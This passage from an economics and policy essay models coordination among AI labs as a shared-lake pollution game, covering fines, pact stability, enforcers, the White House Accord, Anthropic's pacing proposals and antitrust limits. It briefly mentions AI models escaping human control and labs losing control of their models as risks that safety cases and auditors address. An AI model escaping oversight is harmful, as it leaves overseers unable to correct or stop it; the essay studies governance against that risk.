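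The EU's 3 per cent rate applies to breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. The act's top rate of 7 per cent, or €35 million, applies only to banned uses of AI. For a lab with $50 billion in yearly sales, 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion. That would outweigh the gain from many small breaches, but not the gain from winning a trillion-dollar market.

Both American states considered much larger fines. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have set fines at up to 10 per cent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If the computing power for a training run cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the present limit. The first version of New York's law, which Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) reproduces, allowed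 fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act also requires a form of permission, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026). For this statement, a lab mainly has to file information and pay a share of costs, and it doesn't have to prove that its model is safe.

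The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Its AI task force warned in October 2026 that it would not tolerate late incident reports, but it didn't specify the consequences (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Courts have not yet settled whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm. That uncertainty makes a penalty less likely and so weakens its deterrent effect, even where the possible damages are large.

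None of these fines depends on the combined risk from all labs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists what New York can fine a developer for: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own safety framework. A lab owes nothing for a rival's breach, and nothing if the combined risk rises while every lab keeps to its own rules.

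The last item on New York's list is the closest to a ceiling. A lab could write a limit on risk into its framework, and the state could fine it for exceeding that limit. But the lab would choose the limit, and if it expected to exceed a strict one, it would be better off setting a loose one. Even strict limits for each lab wouldn't cap the total risk, which would still rise whenever a new lab arrived.

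## Who would join and who would enforce a shared limit on AI labs

Every fine on the lake so far has needed a regulator with power over all five firms. No government has that power over all the leading AI labs, which work in more than one country. The labs could agree on a limit themselves, as countries do when they sign an environmental treaty, but any lab could then refuse to sign.

### A pact that stops at three members

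Suppose there is no regulator and some of the firms sign a pact to maximise their joint payoff. Assume for now that members keep their word. In a pact of k firms, each unit of pollution does the members k units of harm in total, so each member emits up to the point where 10 − e = k. An outsider counts only its own share of the harm and emits 9.

| Members | Each member emits | Total | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
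|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 45 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 43 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 39 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 33 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

Larger pacts are better for everyone, but outsiders always do better than members, because they get the cleaner water without cutting anything.

In 1983 the economist Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues devised a stability test for cartels, which Barrett and others later applied to environmental treaties. A pact is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, once the remaining members have adjusted. The full pact fails this test because leaving raises a firm's payoff from 12.5 to 16.5, and a pact of four fails because leaving raises it from 9 to 10.5. In a pact of three, a member gets 6.5 whether it stays or leaves, and no outsider would gain by becoming the fourth. If indifferent firms join, the stable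 pact has three members and removes 6 of the 20 excess units.

The pact would still have three members if fifty firms shared the lake, because a firm's incentive to leave depends on the size of the pact, not the number of firms on the lake. A firm that leaves a pact of k members gains (k² − 1)/2 in profit and loses 2(k − 1) through dirtier water, so it gains overall whenever k is above 3. Other payoffs would give other numbers, so this result doesn't predict that three labs would sign.

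A group penalty makes matters worse if only members have to pay it. Suppose each of five firms agrees to pay 4 for every unit of total pollution above 25, and then one withdraws and emits 9. The other four stay at 5, the total is 29, and each of them owes 16 for pollution it didn't cause. They end up with −7.5 each, while the firm that withdrew earns 20.5 and owes nothing.

### A rule that everyone must join

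The firms could write into the pact that it takes effect only if all five sign. A firm that refuses would get 4.5 instead of 12.5, so it signs. Treaties often contain a weaker version of this rule. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, could take effect only after 55 countries had joined, including enough rich ones to account for 55 per cent of the rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions. If the lake pact needs only four signatures, four firms sign and the fifth stays out.

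A rule that the pact takes effect only if all five firms join may not be credible. If one firm refuses, the other four can drop the rule and form a smaller pact, earning 9 each, twice what they would earn with no pact. A firm that expects this will refuse and earn 16.5.

But a pact of four isn't stable either. If the first departure leads to a second, the pact shrinks to three and the firm that left first gets 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gave up. Firms that look this far ahead would stay in the full pact without any special rule. Whether the full pact holds therefore depends on what its members expect to happen after the first departure, and a lab that wanted to leave would do best if it could convince its rivals that no other lab would leave.

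### Paying for an enforcer

Members may also break their word, so a pact needs an enforcer. In 1993 the economist Akira Okada modelled an N-person prisoners' dilemma in which the players can create their own. Each player first decides whether to take part. The participants then decide together whether to pay for an agency that punishes any of them who defect. Finally, the players choose whether to cooperate.

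Suppose the lake's enforcer costs a fixed sum each year, which the members split equally. The table shows which pact is stable at each cost.

| Yearly cost of the enforcer | Members | Total pollution | Member's payoff after paying | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 39 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 33 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 8.5 | – |
| 45 | none | 45 | – | 4.5 |

Up to a point, a more expensive enforcer leads more firms to join the pact and leaves its members better off. At a cost of 10, three firms wouldn't pay for the enforcer, so a pact of four collapses if any member leaves. At a cost of 20, even four firms wouldn't pay, so all five have to join.

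The pact of four is also hard to form because every firm would rather be the one that stays out. If the firms choose independently and none has a special claim to stay out, in equilibrium each joins with a probability of 4/7, and four or more join only 29 per cent of the time. At a cost of 20 this problem disappears, because firms gain nothing by staying out.

Michael Kosfeld and Arno Riedl tested such a game with Okada in an experiment published in 2009. Players in groups of four could set up an institution that made its members contribute to a common fund. They often did, and contributions rose. However, they were unwilling to set one up if some players would stay outside and benefit, even where standard theory predicted that they would form one anyway. People like these would make the all-or-nothing rule believable, because they would prefer no pact to one with a free rider. But they would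 also let a single refusal prevent a worthwhile pact of four.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024) studied the minimum number of players who must pay for an institution before it can exist. In their model, players who pay share the cost, and strategies that earn more spread through a large population. The institution fines people who don't contribute to the common good and also people who contribute but won't pay for the institution. With large enough fines, players who pay for both the common good and the institution can hold out against free riders, but only if there are already enough of them, which leaves open how such a group would form.

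An enforcer for AI labs would probably cost little compared with their revenue. METR assessed Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. If one lab stayed out, the others could probably still fund the enforcer, so cost alone would not pressure each lab to join. The labs would have to create that pressure by agreement or get it from a government.

### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a pact among the labs is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later statements. The accord's name overstates its content, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott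 and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The Accord runs to two pages and describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

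*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies set for this work. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold the first board review. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

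The Accord doesn't limit how fast a company may go or how much risk the six may create together, and it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word. It creates no new regulatory requirements, although it states that lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. He also told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. On the lake, firms without a regulator can police one another only by polluting more or by agreeing on compensation beforehand. The Accord contains no agreement on compensation.

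All six companies signed the Accord, but this is weak evidence that they would accept a real limit. Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties attract many members when they achieve little, and hiring an auditor costs a large lab very little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord may be more useful for putting auditors and board committees in place, because any later limit would need people who already know how each lab works.

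Outside evaluators alone don't restrain AI labs. In his essays, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

### What Anthropic did alone

In his first essay, in September, Amodei set out three steps. Every leading lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably, but their responses didn't oblige them to do anything.

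At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved from coordination between companies towards legislation. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a lab that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

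Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and put off its next large training run by six weeks, while continuing other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
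| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones |
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. They rest on the generous assumption that a waiting period applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, they suggest that the 14-day wait matters more than the delayed training run that made headlines. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, also thinks 14 days could prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts work on its successor. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement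 from dangerous capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks.

The lake example shows why a lone firm might take a small step and stop there. If the other four emit 9, a firm that cuts its own emissions by x units loses x²/2 and gives its neighbours a total benefit of 4x. It loses 0.5 and benefits them by 4 if it cuts 1 unit, and loses 8 and benefits them by 16 if it cuts 4. A firm with a conscience or a reputation to protect could accept the small loss from the first unit, but each further unit adds a larger loss.

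Amodei expects small steps to spread to other labs. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, one lab's restraint changes the other labs' payoffs, which a firm on the lake can't do. But recruits can reward only practices they can see, and they may care more about being at the leading lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a lab that races to lead on safety pushes its rivals to race too. In Gan's model, where labs respond only to payoffs, one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

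The labs also disagree about what to limit. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that there should be evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. In Reece's reading, Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how capable it becomes. A pact would have to limit one or both.

### A government cap on each company

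A government could restrain the labs without their agreement. The AI Futures Project's suggested cap on each company's monthly risk would work this way. To show that it was within the cap, a company could present a safety case, a structured argument that its model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to stop development until it had addressed their concerns.

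Under this approach, auditors judge each company separately and halt only that company, so careful labs aren't punished for a careless one as they would be under a group penalty. The approach also doesn't depend on a pact that labs could leave. However, auditors have to measure each lab's risk, and nothing limits the total risk across labs.

By 30 November the AI Futures Project's own blog had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which makes two main objections to relying on safety cases. The first is that blocking a dangerous model comes late and ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a lab's research methods. The second is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and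 Westover expects the result to be "a sort of safetywashing or regulatory capture".

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, while Amodei would rather block models that cross capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. A regulator could do both, using the cap to slow everyone down and blocking particular models that seemed too dangerous, and neither measure would require it to judge total risk.

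Whoever sets the cap needs the power to enforce it. Lifland accepts that a government able to block models will have to make contested judgements, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh their own risks. Britain doesn't yet have such a power. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's rules, along with independent checks on safety claims and controls on training and internal use. In the United States, Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of severe harm, as Neely (2026) describes in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*.

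### Clauses that loosen when a rival goes ahead

Some labs' own safety policies create a different kind of link between companies. In the version of its Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and make sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger. It would also press the American government to act.

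Suppose every firm on the lake promises to emit 5 unless another firm emits more, in which case it may emit up to 9. One firm then emits 9. Under the proportional group penalty of 4, the other four would stay at 5, for a total of 29. Under the clause, they would all move to 9, for a total of 45. The penalty gives a firm a reason to hold back even when a rival doesn't, and the clause removes that reason just when the lake is getting dirtier. A fixed group penalty also stops giving firms a reason to hold back once the total has passed the ceiling, but that is a flaw in its design, whereas the clause releases firms on purpose.

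The clauses protect a careful lab from making a sacrifice for nothing, and without that protection a lab might not adopt a safety policy at all. They may also deter breaches, since a rule that lets everyone loosen their policies after one breach works like a trigger strategy. But as with a trigger strategy, the threat is weak against a lab that expects to win the race soon.

One more careless lab adds little to the danger from terrorists if they could already get the same help from another lab's model. But it does add to the danger that a lab loses control of its own model, since each careless lab is another place where that could happen.

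False alarms can also trigger the clauses. If each of five labs independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has gone ahead, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will. That lab then loosens its safeguards, which gives its rivals a valid reason to loosen theirs. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first would reduce this risk, but facts about a rival's unreleased models are hard to confirm. A pact could replace these clauses with a rule requiring labs to report suspicions to the auditors and keep their own safeguards until the auditors answer.

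### Agreements between competitors

A pact to go slower may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without asking why they were made. Courts might be suspicious of a pact on the lake because members cut from 9 units to 7, and if production falls with pollution, their customers have less to buy. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

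A president's encouragement doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known about it and let it continue. So the Accord's promise of regular meetings on safety standards doesn't permit the companies to agree on a pace of development.

The labs can lawfully campaign together for a law, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. An agreement on common safety tests would be easier to defend than one on training schedules. Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption, as it has for much of the insurance business. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a personal blog post, claims that an antitrust waiver for the leading labs is one of the real aims of Amodei's proposal. An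 exemption could do harm if it also let the labs coordinate prices or divide customers, so it would have to cover only the limit, and its terms would have to be public.

If a government sets the limit and collects the penalty, as the regulator does in the pollution theorem, the labs don't need to agree with one another. This avoids most of the legal difficulty of a voluntary pact.

### Developers outside the pact

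Suppose the fifth firm is across the lake in another country and emits 9 units whatever the others do. If the other four insist on a total of 25, they have to share 16 units, and each earns 7. If they instead set the limit that is best for the four of them, each emits 6 and earns 9. Either way, they do better than the 4.5 each would earn without a limit, so restraint is still worthwhile for them, though less rewarding than if the fifth firm joined.

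An outsider could do more damage with AI than with pollution. If the danger depends on whichever developer is ahead, restraint helps only until the outsider takes the lead. How long a limit on American labs could last would then depend on their lead over China, and whether that is long enough would depend on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

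A domestic limit would probably slow some outsiders too. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. The firm on the far shore doesn't depend on its neighbours in this way. But the limit would slow a Chinese lab less if the lab could make the advances itself, and a long American pause would give it more reason to try.

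Members can also penalize a firm for staying out. The fifth firm earns 16.5 outside a pact of four and would earn 12.5 as a member, so a penalty of more than 4 would bring it in. That is half the penalty needed to stop a lone defector, because the other four loosen their own limit when a firm stays out but not when a member secretly breaks the limit. A trade restriction could serve as this penalty if the members promised to lift it once the outsider joined. Amodei wants export controls on advanced chips to stay while the countries talk, and according to Mowshowitz he supports three bills to tighten them. Controls that remain whatever China does may slow its labs, but they give China no reason to accept a limit.

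A regulator can fine a developer for publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but it can't fine thousands of unknown people who later remove the safeguards. The penalty has to apply before publication, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accordingly calls for stronger safeguards where a release is irreversible. If a developer is in a country without such rules, member countries would again have to rely on trade restrictions. Restricting open models would also hurt outside researchers, who use them to study safety, and small companies, which use them to compete with large ones.

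### The charge that a limit protects the leaders

A limit on the total gives existing firms a reason to keep others out. If five firms share 25 units, each earns 12.5, but if a sixth joins and takes an equal share, each earns about 8. A fixed group penalty also hurts newcomers most, because a billion-dollar fine that the largest lab could easily absorb would put a small one out of business. Leading labs might also welcome a limit that preserved their lead.

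Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for the race to slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Neely has a narrower worry about Anthropic's draft bill, which is that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Much will depend on details such as the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply to the court, and the full draft hasn't been published.

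A limit can still be a good idea if the leading labs support it out of self-interest. On the lake, all five firms favour the ceiling because it raises their profits, and it also cleans the water. The terms of the limit are the greater danger, but lawmakers can change them. They could auction shares of the limit instead of allocating them by labs' past size, reserve some for new entrants, and scale penalties to a company's revenue. An auction would still favour labs with plenty of cash. Labs also shouldn't set the level of the limit, because Fudenberg and Koh found that the most profitable arrangement for firms isn't always the safest.

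Some of what Amodei asks for would subject Anthropic to more control. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and as opposing any weakening of liability for harm. But Amodei also says that responsibility "should be apportioned based on fault". A group penalty deliberately breaks that principle by charging every lab for an excess that one of them may have caused. A lab could therefore support a slower pace and tough enforcement but still reject a group penalty.
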